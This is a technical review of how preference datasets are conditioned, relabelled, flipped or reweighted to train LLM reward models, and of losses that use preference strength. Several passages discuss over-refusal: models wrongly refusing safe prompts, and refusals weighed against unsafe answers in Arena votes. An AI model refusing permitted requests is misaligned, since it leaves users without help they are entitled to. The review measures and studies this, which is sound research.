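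On the unseen principles, the 8-billion-parameter model ranked 81.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 82.5% for GPT-4.1. The Qwen3 model it started from scored 71.3%, and three ordinary reward models scored 63.0% to 71.4%. When Yu and colleagues removed the principles from both training and testing, accuracy fell to 67.4%. A large fall was likely, because the principles had determined the labels. RABench is also a weaker test than the reversals, since the responses to each prompt came from models that were all trying to follow the same principle. A generally capable model probably follows any principle better, so a judge of general quality would rank some pairs correctly without reading the principle.

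Yu and colleagues tested reward models on RM-Bench, which measures whether style keeps a model from detecting errors of substance. They gave every model the same principle, which put factual correctness ahead of length and presentation, so any gain reflects training to use the principle. RewardAnything scored 86.4%, compared with 83.9% for the best rival, a model with 32 billion parameters, and 63.0% to 72.6% for ordinary reward models.

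Other developers in 2025 and 2026 have used a rubric, a list of criteria specific to one prompt. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRubrics*, gave a language model labeled response pairs from UltraFeedback and other open sources and asked for criteria that explained each label. The criteria include hard rules, such as using fewer than two paragraphs, and broader principles, such as keeping a consistent tone. The same model then judged each pair using its rubric, and the researchers kept only the rubrics that reproduced the original label. They trained one model to write rubrics from the prompt alone and another to choose a response using them. Together, these two 8-billion-parameter models averaged 70.1% across a set of benchmarks, mostly about instruction following. The best earlier model of similar size averaged 61.7%, and a Qwen3 model without this training that wrote its own rubrics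 averaged 57.7%.

*CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adds a step before the rubric is written. A large language model analyses each response on the dimensions that matter for the prompt, quoting evidence for its findings, and then condenses the differences into a few criteria. Training the rubric writer took 3,000 examples. All the judges in the table below are the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

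| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 79.7% | 74.7% | 74.9% |
| Rubrics written in one step | 86.0% | 75.0% | 75.9% |
| CDRRM, judge not trained further | 90.4% | 86.1% | 80.8% |
| CDRRM, judge trained on 3,000 examples | 92.0% | 85.8% | 83.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the rubrics, since the judge showed most of it before training. The trained judge scored 78.4% on RMB's harmlessness questions, well below its 88.1% on helpfulness.

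### Who chooses the condition

At deployment, the developer of a conditioned model must decide which criterion applies. InternLM2's software has to assign each query to a domain, and the query from the man with the noisy rooster fits both helpfulness and harmlessness. When only one context is correct, the bound from Pitis and colleagues includes the difference between the model's gap in that context and its gap in the chosen one. On the disputed pair that difference is 2.20 + 1.39 = 3.59, far more than a decent reward model's scoring error.

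Conditioning can give a developer much of the control that separate models offer. One network can score each response under both conditions, and the developer can apply a written rule to the two scores. This takes about twice as much compute as scoring each response once. A limit on harm would also need a zero point for the harm score, which neither a tag nor a system prompt supplies.

Another option is to write the priorities into a single condition. Yu and colleagues trained a language model to refuse harmful requests, avoid refusing safe ones, and offer alternatives gently when it refused. They used one principle that ranked these conflicting goals and 2,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, without any of the dataset's preference labels. The trained model wrongly refused slightly fewer safe prompts than a model trained with an ordinary reward model, and more of its refusals offered alternatives.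 In a separate comparison on RM-Bench, principles with clear priorities and structured rules worked best.

A developer can also infer the condition from a user's earlier choices. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo invent five user profiles and label the reversal test as each user would. Without a profile, CARM agreed with these labels 52.8% of the time. Agreement rose to 63.7% with a profile inferred from two choices, 76.2% with one inferred from 32 choices, and 80.3% with the true profile. Real people are probably less consistent than an invented profile, so inferring their profiles might take more choices.

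### How often models ignore it

The reversal test used reasonable criteria. Pitis and colleagues also tried a perverse one on 1,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, telling the judge that the user wanted examples of bad answers and that poor responses should score higher. If a model agreed with 77% of the voters' choices without a criterion and reversed every ranking with this one, its agreement would fall to 23%.

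| Judge | No criterion | Bad answers wanted |
|---|---|---|
| UltraRM, 13B | 77.1% | 71.9% |
| Mistral reward model, 7B | 77.6% | 64.8% |
| CARM, 7B | 77.2% | 51.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70B | 77.8% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0% | 39.3% |

UltraRM, which had followed about three quarters of the reasonable criteria, mostly behaved as before. Even CARM's agreement fell only to about chance. Training on reversals evidently teaches a model to weigh one merit against another, but this skill transfers poorly to a criterion that contradicts merit altogether.

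*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports worse results on medical conversations. The researchers reversed the meaning of the rubric for 1,000 conversations and left the conversations and responses unchanged. The judge changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases with responses by Gemma and 32.2% with responses by Llama. Some of the unchanged verdicts may be correct. For example, a response that never mentions doctors fails both a rubric that rewards advising a visit to a doctor and one that rewards advising against it. But this could hardly account for two thirds of the cases.

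*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) found that judges could apply criteria that went against the crowd's preference, but were clearly less accurate on them than on criteria that agreed with it. The gap persisted across Qwen3 models of different sizes. The researchers suggest that the models absorbed the crowd's preferences during their own training. A developer who conditions on harmlessness because the rest of the pool favours helpfulness is therefore asking for the kind of judgment these models are worse at.

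The remedy is training data in which only the criterion determines the label. For *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a criterion for each existing pair that supported one response or the other, then had three smaller models check that the label followed from it. Their reward model, which receives the criterion as a system message, reached 75.3% accuracy on text when ties counted as a possible answer. Trained without the pairs that carried criteria, it reached 54.9%, below the 61.4% of the model before any preference training. Ordinary preference pairs seem to have made it less responsive to criteria. A developer who adds system prompts to a pool of ordinary datasets shouldn't assume that the model uses them, and should run a reversal test on the criteria that matter.

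### Whether a rubric explains a label or excuses it

Rubrics written from labelled pairs have a different problem, because the writer already knows which response won. If the winner of a Reddit pair is short and funny, a rubric that rewards brevity and one that rewards humour both recover the label. The filter in *OpenRubrics* would keep either, although the voters may have cared about neither. If the label is wrong, the filter keeps a rubric that favours the wrong response. Liu, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may reflect biases in the underlying data and models.

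Pitis and colleagues' experiments suggest how much a criterion can reveal about the answer. GPT-4 wrote a likely context for each Chatbot Arena pair. CARM's accuracy was 78.1% when GPT-4 had seen only the prompt and both responses, and 90.9% when GPT-4 had also seen the voter's choice. Some of that difference may be real information about what the voter wanted, but the rest comes from contexts that restate the label. In the extreme case, a context could simply name the preferred response, and the only difficulty left would be choosing the context.

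CDRRM's rubric writer sees both responses even at test time, though not the label. In one example, where the longer response broke off in mid-sentence, it wrote a rule that the summary must not do so. This is sensible judging, but the rule is part of the verdict rather than a standard set beforehand. Liu, Yan and colleagues also found that deleting one or two items from each rubric in an existing dataset and retraining hardly changed accuracy, from 95.7% to 95.2% and 95.4%. They attributed this to redundant rubrics, but it could equally mean that the judge made little use of them.

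*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains the rubric writer and the judge to maximise agreement with the preference labels, which rewards any rubric that leads to the right label. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) found that this kind of reinforcement learning on the rubric writer raised preference accuracy but lowered the fidelity of the rubrics. Their method derives the criteria from the task and uses the labels only to filter a teacher model's outputs. It was more accurate on average than rubric-based models that compare responses in pairs, so good accuracy evidently does not require knowing the responses in advance.

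In *C2* (2026), the judge first marks each rubric as helpful or misleading, then ignores the misleading ones when it decides. This protects against carelessly written rubrics, but it is less suitable when a developer chose the criterion deliberately, because a judge that has learned the crowd's preferences might mark an unpopular criterion as misleading and ignore it.

Even accurate rubrics don't settle a conflict between datasets. If one dataset rewards a full answer and another rewards a refusal to the same kind of prompt, the rubric writer learns to produce both kinds of rubric, and the mix of its training data influences which one it produces for a new prompt. ArmoRM's gate has the same weakness. A developer can avoid it by openly choosing a criterion from the instructions given to labellers, which Anthropic and NVIDIA have described. Reddit's voters received no instructions, so for SHP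 a bare tag describes the labels better than any criterion written afterwards.

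## The case for relabelling, filtering or reweighting to one standard

A conditioned reward model keeps every dataset's standard, so somebody still has to pick one for each prompt. Supporters of cleaning the data would rather pick one standard before training and make the labels agree with it. They argue that a chatbot has to answer each prompt in one way, so labels that favour the opposite answer only make the reward model's scores less clear.

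The developer can change the unwanted labels, drop them or give them less weight. Suppose 90 of 100 helpfulness labellers and 20 of 100 harmlessness labellers chose response A in the disputed pair from earlier, and the developer wants harmlessness to be the standard for prompts of this kind.

| Treatment of the helpfulness labels | Labels for A | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 110 of 200 | 0.20 |
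| Count each as half | 65 of 150 | −0.27 |
| Drop them | 20 of 100 | −1.39 |
| Relabel the pairs for harmlessness | 40 of 200 | −1.39 |
| Flip them | 30 of 200 | −1.73 |

Dropping and relabelling give the same gap, but relabelling leaves twice as many labels to learn from. Flipping the labels overcorrects, because it turns a 90% preference for A into a 10% one, while the harmlessness labellers choose A 20% of the time. Unlike relabelling, though, flipping doesn't require a new judgment on every pair.

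### Flipping a thousand Arena votes

Movva and colleagues tested flipping labels on the Chatbot Arena feature that troubled them most, voters' tendency to choose an unsafe answer over a refusal. They swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest, then trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the relabelled data. They evaluated the model on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. Each question requires picking the best of four responses, so guessing scores 25%.

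Without any flips the model scored 8.9%, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. With 1,000 flips it scored 46.2%, and its accuracy on the other categories, including mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the original model's 95% confidence interval. The votes came from two Arena releases with about 240,000 votes in total before filtering, so the flips probably changed no more than one or two per cent of the labels. So few flips were enough because the fitted score depends on the balance of labels among similar prompts, and relatively few Arena prompts pair a refusal with a toxic answer.

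The repaired model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. A reward model that Liu and colleagues trained from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model on their own cleaned data scored 93.1%. Flipping removed a harmful preference from the Arena votes, but few of the votes would train a model to prefer safe responses. It also did not remove every unsafe preference. Arena's voters imposed a 14% penalty on responses that avoided sexual descriptions, and the effect remained after Movva and colleagues removed every pair in which either response refused.

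Mathematics is a weak test for side effects, because a model that had learned to favour refusals too much would fail first on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as the "Christmas Crack" recipe in Meta's tests. The experiment also used only Arena's votes. The log-odds formula suggests that the flips would bring Arena closer to HH-RLHF's red-teaming labels in a pool, but nobody has trained on that pool to check.

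The same 1,000 flips also change chatbot rankings based on Arena's votes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 Elo points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Newer models tended to lose the most, which suggests that they refuse less often. A developer who tests a cleaned reward model against the original votes would therefore count the repair as a loss of accuracy.

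### Relabelling at scale

One feature in one dataset is a manageable repair. For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues started from 40 million public pairs, and used a small amount of human checking to steer a large amount of automatic labelling. The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. Each round had four steps:

1. Language models write notes on each pair: the type of task, whether it has an objective answer, how controversial it is, what a good response needs, and a guideline for judging it. Annotators correct the notes on some of the pairs and label them. They may use search engines and language models, but the verdict has to be their own. These pairs form the gold set.
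2. A reward model trains on pairs that language models have labelled, the silver set, and takes a test on the gold set.
3. Software looks for unchecked pairs that resemble the ones the reward model found hard. If the model gave the human choice a probability p above 0.5, the software fetches 8(1 − p) similar pairs, rounded up. If p was 0.5 or less, it fetches eight. A probability of 0.9 brings in one new pair, and 0.6 brings in four.
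4. Several language models label the new pairs after reading similar pairs from the gold set as examples. Their combined verdicts join the silver set.

In the second stage, which involved no people, Liu and colleagues ran the best reward model from the first stage on the remaining pairs and had language models judge those where it disagreed with the original label. They also trained a reward model on the gold set alone. They kept a pair only if its original label agreed with this gold model and with either the language models or the best reward model. About 26 million pairs passed and 14 million failed.

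They measured the value of human checking by repeating the eight rounds without it. The table gives the average score on six benchmarks after the last round, using results from an early version of the project.

| Training labels | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original labels | 72.2 |
| Kept pairs, no human guidance | 74.2 |
| Same, plus rejected pairs with their labels flipped | 74.5 |
| Kept pairs, with human guidance | 79.0 |
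| Same, plus rejected pairs with their labels flipped | 83.0 |

Flipped pairs added four points with human guidance, so many of the rejected labels must have been consistently wrong by the benchmarks' standard. If those labels had been random, flipping them would only have produced more random labels. Without guidance, flipped pairs added almost nothing. In the final models, adding flipped pairs from the 14 million raised the average on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. People who reviewed random samples agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the flipped ones. When two older reward models did the filtering instead, the figures were 71% and 60%.

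A smaller experiment measured what the human annotators contributed. The reward model improved by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 points when they also had the language models' notes, and by 3.2 points under the full protocol, which included search engines and tools for running code. Most of the gain came with the tools for checking facts and code, which help correct errors but can't determine whether a joke is better than a plain answer. About three quarters of the pairs had objective answers. These results are strong evidence for removing mistakes from a pool, but weaker evidence that one standard can settle differences of taste or values.

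The standard also came from very few people. Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the researchers, labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months. The total was roughly 100,000 pairs, equal to 0.4% of the 26 million. HH-RLHF had drawn the same complaint because about 20 workers supplied most of its early data. Here the annotators had much more influence, because their choices determined which of other people's labels were kept.

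There are cheaper ways to relabel a dataset. *AURA* (2026) treats a judge model's labels as provisional, estimates the chance that a person would agree with each one, and sends a limited number of selected pairs to human reviewers. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) relabelled HH-RLHF with a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. In a human evaluation, a language model trained on the probe's labels won 76.2% of its comparisons with one trained on 50,000 original labels. This result is consistent with the audits that found many doubtful labels in HH-RLHF, but the evaluation was too small to be strong evidence.

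### What a judge model brings with it

Both judge models and the software that records their verdicts make mistakes. Users who sorted UltraFeedback's responses by overall mark found some with a 10, the top mark, alongside a highly negative critique from the same judge. A quick check found hundreds of cases, and further work narrowed the problem to roughly 2,000 examples. The faulty marks were also in the preference pairs prepared for training Zephyr, an open chatbot.

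Giving a bad answer a 10 does more damage than a random error, because the common conversion takes the response with the highest mark as the chosen one, so the bad answer nearly always wins. If each of the 2,000 cases fell on a different instruction, about 3% of UltraFeedback's instructions would have a bad answer as the preferred response. The problem did not affect Cui and colleagues' main reward model, which they trained on averages of the four aspect marks. The faulty marks may partly explain why their other model, trained on overall marks, did worse on the WebGPT comparisons.

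A judge can also work perfectly and still apply a criterion that the developer doesn't want. *Helpful or Safe?* compares three scorers with the labels on 500 random pairs from the version of UltraFeedback with one winner per prompt. Two general reward models agreed with the labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, while ArmoRM's safety head agreed on 45.2%. The last figure is about two standard errors below 50%, so the labels look roughly unrelated to safety and perhaps slightly opposed to it.

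The general models' agreement with GPT-4's verdicts is less impressive than it seems, because both models may have agreed partly by having learned from those verdicts. ArmoRM as a whole had learned from UltraFeedback's ratings. *Helpful or Safe?* describes the other model, Skywork-Reward-V2, as trained without UltraFeedback, but Liu and colleagues drew on the RLHFlow pool, which includes it.

The judge's instructions matter as much as the choice of judge. When Driss and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash relabel Chatbot Arena's pairs, they told it to take the user's perspective and consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and, where it applied, creativity, but they didn't mention harm. Relabelling the toxic Arena prompts this way might preserve the preference that Movva and colleagues set out to remove.

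Using several language models as judges helps offset their individual biases. Liu and colleagues combined the votes of several models because they noticed that the models had strong and differing biases. But voting does not remove a bias that the judges share. Without human examples, their models matched the gold labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. After reading similar human-labelled pairs, they matched 93% and 84%. The judges learned the annotators' standard from these examples, which is an advantage only if the developer wants that standard.

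### Learning a weight for each pair

Driss and colleagues leave the labels alone and change how much each one counts. The developer supplies a target set, a small collection of pairs labelled to the desired standard. The reward model trains on the large pool with the loss

L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓᵢ is the Bradley-Terry loss on pair i and wᵢ is the weight of that pair, which starts at 1. After a stretch of training, usually 5% to 10% of a full run, the software measures the model's loss on the target set. It then works backwards through the training steps to find gᵢ, the rate at which the target loss would change if pair i had counted slightly more. This quantity is called a metagradient. Each weight then moves in the direction that lowers the target loss:

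wᵢ ← max(0, wᵢ − η gᵢ),

where η sets the size of the step. In some of the experiments the software used only the sign of gᵢ and moved weights in steps of 0.1. A pair that raised the target loss at ten updates in a row would then fall from a weight of 1 to 0 and drop out.

In the main test, the pool was 155,577 votes from Chatbot Arena and the target set was 6,796 pairs about science, mathematics and code. Specialist annotators had labelled some of these pairs, and the rest had a mathematically correct winner. On an equal number of held-out pairs of the same kind, learned weights cut the loss from 0.6631, for the unweighted model, to 0.5572. Giving every response a 50% chance produces a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model did little better than guessing. The geometric mean of the probability given to the right answer rose from 51.5% to 57.3%. In a separate comparison, Driss and colleagues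 tried several methods that estimate each pair's influence on the target and discard the least useful pairs. The best of these, TRAK, reached a loss of 0.619, against 0.578 for learned weights.

Driss and colleagues compared ways of using good target pairs, including simply training on them, at several budgets. Reserving 250 pairs for setting the weights and adding the rest to the training pool always gave the lowest test loss. Weights learned with a 0.5-billion-parameter model also improved models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, which avoids repeating the compute-intensive step of learning them. A rule with 4,609 parameters that calculates a pair's weight from embeddings of its text did about as well as learning a separate weight for each pair, and it also worked on pairs it had never seen.

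The method also improved results for the mixture of human and Gemini labels, which had been disappointing when every pair counted equally. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the Arena voters on only 68% of pairs. With learned weights, a model trained on the Gemini labels alone came much closer to the performance of one trained on the human votes, and a model trained on the mixture beat both. The target set was 3,000 Arena votes on specialised prompts, and the test set had 547 pairs, so small differences between the models are weak evidence. The weights can also overfit a target set of this size. When the pool was the full 155,577 votes, the first few updates lowered the test loss and later ones raised it.

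Driss and colleagues prove a result for a simplified case, linear regression in which half of the training labels are systematically wrong. As the pool grows, choosing the subset that best fits the target drives the model's error to zero, even with only four target examples. Training on the whole pool and then fine-tuning on the target examples leaves some error however large the pool gets. The proof assumes a search over every possible subset, which the real method can't carry out, and a chosen subset no larger than the number of correctly labelled examples.

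### Who chose the target

The target set determines how every conflict in the pool is resolved. On the disputed pair, if the target labels came from people judging harmlessness, labels for response A would lose weight and the gap would move from 0.20 towards −1.39. It would move towards 2.20 if they came from people judging helpfulness. The held-out loss would improve in both cases, because the test pairs come from the same source as the target pairs. A lower test loss therefore shows only that the method fits the chosen standard better, whether or not that standard is a good one.

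Defenders can answer that every method needs a standard from somewhere, and that people can read and dispute a few thousand target pairs. That is an advantage over a pool whose proportions nobody chose. A developer could also learn weights from two target sets and compare them. Pairs that gain weight under one set and lose it under the other are good candidates for label conflict, which the usual accuracy tests don't reveal.

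Learned weights are never negative, so they can reduce a label's influence to zero but cannot reverse the label. On the disputed pair, 90 of the 200 labels go against response A, so down-weighting enough of the others could lower the pooled rate for A to match the target labellers' rate. If all 200 labels had favoured A, no weights could teach the model to prefer the other response. Voters on Arena's toxic prompts overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer, so there are few labels for the safe answer to upweight, and flipping or relabelling works better.

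### The standards that cleaning removes

Some of the labels a filter rejects are honest minority opinions. In the Community Alignment dataset, Movva and colleagues found that annotators strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs overall, but estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. The preference also varied with age, gender and education. Relabelling every pair in favour of lists would treat that 18% as mistaken and would affect some groups more than others.

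Labels that depart from the majority's taste contain usable information. When Movva and colleagues let a model learn each person's preference between paragraphs and lists from 16 conversations, the AUC of its predictions of that person's other choices improved by 1.1%. The gain is small, but it came from a single feature, and cleaning the dataset to match the majority's taste would have removed it.

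Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators had to follow a guideline for each pair instead of their own preference, and that pairs were discarded when an annotator couldn't decide. People working without language models matched the gold labels on only 76% of subjective pairs, so a different group of annotators would probably have labelled those pairs noticeably differently. Liu and colleagues warn that some flipped pairs may reflect judgments that few people share, or that current benchmarks don't test. The benchmark gains can't rule this out, because a model can score higher on a benchmark with one right answer per question by ignoring minority views.

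The strength of the objection depends on the label. Few people would defend a vote for a burglary guide as a minority taste worth keeping, and no value is at stake when an annotator corrects a label that favoured broken code. The objection is stronger for Reddit's preference for jokes, because the voters had no instructions to break. A developer can limit the damage by keeping each original label next to the new one, with the reason for the change. The developer could then rebuild the training set if the standard changed, as PKU-SafeRLHF's double labels allow.

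## Putting ratings, vote counts, margins and ties on one scale

Labels can agree on which response is better but differ on how much better it is. Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. Response A says to blot it and dab on diluted vinegar, and response B says to cover the stain with a rug. A HelpSteer2 annotator marks A "slightly better", GPT-4 rates the responses 8 and 6 out of 10, Reddit votes give them scores of 90 and 30, and HH-RLHF records only that a worker chose A. All four labels are about helpfulness, but a pooled reward model has to convert "slightly better", a two-point difference, a three-to-one ratio and a choice with no stated strength into a single score gap.

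### Noisy sources and the unit of the score

The unit of a Bradley-Terry score comes from how consistently labellers choose. A gap of 1 means that 73% of them pick the higher-scored response. Groups that share a criterion can differ in consistency, and a scale b for each source captures this:

P(A over B) = σ(b × (r(A) − r(B))).

If r is 1 higher for A than for the other response and b is 2, which might describe trained annotators who check facts, 88% of labels favour A. If b is 0.5, which might describe hurried voters, only 62% do. The ordinary loss fixes b at 1 for everybody, so for this same pair it would fit a gap of 2 to the annotators' labels alone and 0.5 to the voters' alone. If the model were trained on an equal mixture and couldn't tell the sources apart, it would predict 75%, which is 13 points too low for the annotators and 13 points too high for the voters.

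The score's unit does not matter when software only ranks responses to the same prompt and one source covers prompts of that kind. It matters when the score is added to another score, such as a cost, or compared with a threshold.

A developer can estimate b for each source while training r. Doubling every b and halving every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the developer has to fix one b at 1 and learn the others relative to it. This works only if the sources overlap. If one source covers only cooking and another only legal advice, 62% agreement on the legal pairs could come from careless voters or from nearly equal answers. HelpSteer3 has this problem because its decisive contractor and its cautious one worked on different prompts. A batch of pairs labelled by both contractors would solve it.

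The scale b also changes how strongly each source affects the scores. When the model scores two responses equally, the gradient of the loss has size b/2, so one label from the annotators produces a gradient four times as large as one from the voters.

A single b can't describe every kind of noise. Voters who waver over close calls may still all reject nonsense, and a low b fits this pattern because agreement still approaches 100% on lopsided pairs. But a worker who clicks the wrong button by accident does so on easy pairs too. If 10% of a source's labels flip at random, agreement never exceeds 90%, however large the gap.

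The experiments in the rest of this section each train on one dataset, so they are good evidence on how to use preference strength within one labelling convention but only indirect evidence on how to match strength between conventions.

### Losses that use strength

Write Δ for r(chosen) − r(rejected) and m for the recorded strength of the preference. The margin loss that UltraRM used is

loss = −ln σ(Δ − m).

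*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for Llama 2's four preference levels, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". Margins distort the predicted probabilities. If 75% of labellers prefer A to B and every label carries a margin of 1, the loss is lowest when A scores 1.78 higher than B, which predicts that 86% prefer A.

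Margins also act as weights in a pool. When two scores are equal, the gradient pushing them apart is 0.5 for a pair without a margin and 0.95 for a pair with a margin of 3. Each pair from a dataset that records preference strength therefore has more influence than a pair from one that records only winners.

Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss for HelpSteer2-Preference, which moves the strength outside:

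loss = −m ln σ(Δ), with m = 1, 2 or 3.

Multiplying a pair's loss by its margin m has the same effect as copying the pair m times. If one annotator calls A "much better" (m = 3) and another calls B "slightly better" (m = 1), the result is the same as three votes to one, and the fitted gap is 1.10 in favour of A.

| Model's gap | Annotators' strength | Ordinary loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
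| 1 | Slightly better (1) | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 1 | Much better (3) | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | Slightly better (1) | 1.31 | 2.13 | 1.31 |
| −3 | Much better (3) | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

The margin loss gives the same penalty, 2.13, for ranking a pair with a strong preference correctly but by too small a gap as for ranking a pair with a slight preference the wrong way round. Wang and colleagues worry that such high losses could push a model away from correct predictions. But the gradient on a correctly ranked pair always widens the gap, so any harm must be indirect, for example because these pairs compete with wrongly ranked ones for the model's capacity.

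Soft labels turn each level into a probability p:

loss = −p ln σ(Δ) − (1 − p) ln σ(−Δ).

Afsharrad and colleagues give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as an example of the values developers choose, which correspond to target gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. They object that all these numbers are guesses.

Regression trains the score s to match a rating y without comparing responses, using a squared loss, (s − y)², in the case of ArmoRM's heads. On HelpSteer2's helpfulness scale, a 3 means "mostly helpful" whatever the other response was like. By contrast, the best Bradley-Terry model from Wang and colleagues scored RewardBench's responses between −33.5 and 2.7, and a response at −15 was as likely to be chosen as rejected. Regression scores are therefore more useful for discarding bad training examples, but they are more sensitive to differences in strictness between judges when datasets are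 pooled. If one judge rates every response one point higher than another judge does, the difference cancels within each pair but gives a regression contradictory targets, even after rescaling like ArmoRM's.

### The HelpSteer2-Preference comparison

Developers had argued about regression and Bradley-Terry without data that suited both. Wang and colleagues had annotators rate each of two responses and then compare them, so that both methods could use the same prompts and responses. They trained every model from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct. The table gives average accuracy over RewardBench's four categories.

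| Training | Started from the language model | Started from the helpfulness regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on five ratings | 92.4 | |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 | |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Regression and the scaled loss performed about equally well, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in them. Their best model combined the two methods. They trained a model on the helpfulness ratings, then used it as the starting point for scaled Bradley-Terry training on the preferences. Finally, they applied ExPO, which moves the weights further along the line from the earlier model to the later one, and reached 94.1.

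In the opposite order, a regression model initialized from the scaled Bradley-Terry model scored 92.2, lower than regression alone. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the regression started with a very large loss, since the Bradley-Terry scores ran from about −35 to 5 and the ratings from 0 to 4.

Differences of less than a point are weak evidence here. Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates for each method, tested several checkpoints on RewardBench and reported the best score, which favours the method whose scores vary most between runs. The gain from adding preferences to ratings is more believable because a control supports it. When they converted the ratings into pairs and used those for the Bradley-Terry stage, the model scored 92.9, no better than the regression model they started from.

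Ratings and preferences differ even when the same people supply both. In HelpSteer2, preferences correlated at 0.90 with differences in helpfulness ratings, but annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings. A developer who converts UltraFeedback's ratings into pairs to match HelpSteer2 probably loses the same kind of detail.

### Learning what "slightly better" means

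Afsharrad and colleagues replace the guessed strengths with thresholds that the model learns. In their model, the probability that an annotator marks A at level k or above is

P(level ≥ k) = σ(Δ − ζₖ),

where Δ is now r(A) − r(B) and ζₖ is the threshold for that level. Suppose the thresholds for "slightly better", "better" and "much better" are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with mirror images for B. At a gap of 1, the model predicts that 12% of annotators will call A much better, 26% better and 24% slightly better, while 20% see no difference and 18% prefer B. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the actual label, and adjusts the scores and thresholds together.

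The thresholds need a penalty on their size. If the model places every training pair in the right interval, doubling all the scores and thresholds always lowers the loss, so without a penalty they grow without limit. The penalty's strength therefore helps set the unit of the score.

They compared six losses using two datasets (HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3), three base models and two benchmarks. Learned symmetric thresholds had the best average in seven of the twelve comparisons, a less consistent advantage than their summary suggests. The scaled loss beat the margin loss in seven of the twelve. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer2, the margin loss beat the scaled loss on RewardBench by 80.2% to 75.7%, the reverse of the result from Wang and colleagues. Which of these losses works better seems to depend on the base model.

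They also report that the threshold model's mistakes were much milder. On RewardBench it made 282 errors to ordinary Bradley-Terry's 433, and the average score gap on an error fell from 3.83 to 0.50. The drop in errors is evidence of improvement, but the smaller gap is harder to interpret because the two models' scores have different units. Dividing all of a model's scores by seven would shrink the gap on its errors about as much without correcting any of them.

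Their noise test is the most relevant result for pooling. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 84.3% with the original labels and stayed between 80.8% and 84.6% when they moved labels by one level, even when they moved every label. They attribute this to the thresholds, which can shift to correct for a systematic bias. A separate set of thresholds for each source might also correct for the difference between a generous contractor and a strict one, given some overlap between sources. They trained on each dataset separately and did not test this.

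Another option is to fix the meaning of the levels before labeling starts. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. Two datasets that used this guideline would share a scale, if annotators can estimate such percentages. The evidence that finer levels help comes from simulation, where labels were sampled from a strong reward model's preference rates, which were treated as true. Small models trained on five-level labels scored 81.0% and 85.8% on RewardBench, compared with 76.7% and 82.4% for those trained on binary labels. The simulated annotators were unbiased by design, but real ones may not be.

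### Vote counts and filtering by strength

Stanford's Reddit dataset SHP includes a score ratio for each pair, the winner's score divided by the loser's. The dataset card suggests training only on pairs above some ratio, such as 2, and taking only a few pairs from each post. On the cooking forum, a model trained this way was more accurate than a model trained on everything for test pairs with ratios below 3.5, and about as accurate on the rest. Cui and colleagues followed this advice for UltraRM, and their filter discarded about half of SHP.

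A ratio ignores how many people voted. Scores of 4 and 2 pass the filter with three net upvotes against one, while scores of 190 and 100 fail. Public scores also attract further votes, so some large ratios reflect an early lead more than a better answer. The filter removes close pairs, so the model gets little evidence of what two equally good comments look like. In a pool, filtering makes SHP's labels look more consistent than they were, which in effect raises SHP's b relative to unfiltered sources.

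Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, keep the close pairs and give each one a target probability based on its votes:

p = (v_A + c) / (v_A + v_B + 2c),

where v_A and v_B are the two scores and c, usually 1, pulls small counts towards 50%. Their example is a thread about cutting the sugar in recipes. Scores of 101 and 9 give 0.91, 15 and 14 give 0.52, and 14 and 9 give 0.60. By this formula the pair with 190 and 100 has a slightly higher target (0.65) than the pair with 4 and 2 (0.63), although the filter would keep only the second. With these targets the best Bradley-Terry gap is ln((v_A + c)/(v_B + c)), which makes the score ratio itself a measure of strength.

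Most readers of a thread never compared the two comments, and a reader who upvoted both counts on both sides, yet the formula treats each vote as a choice between them.

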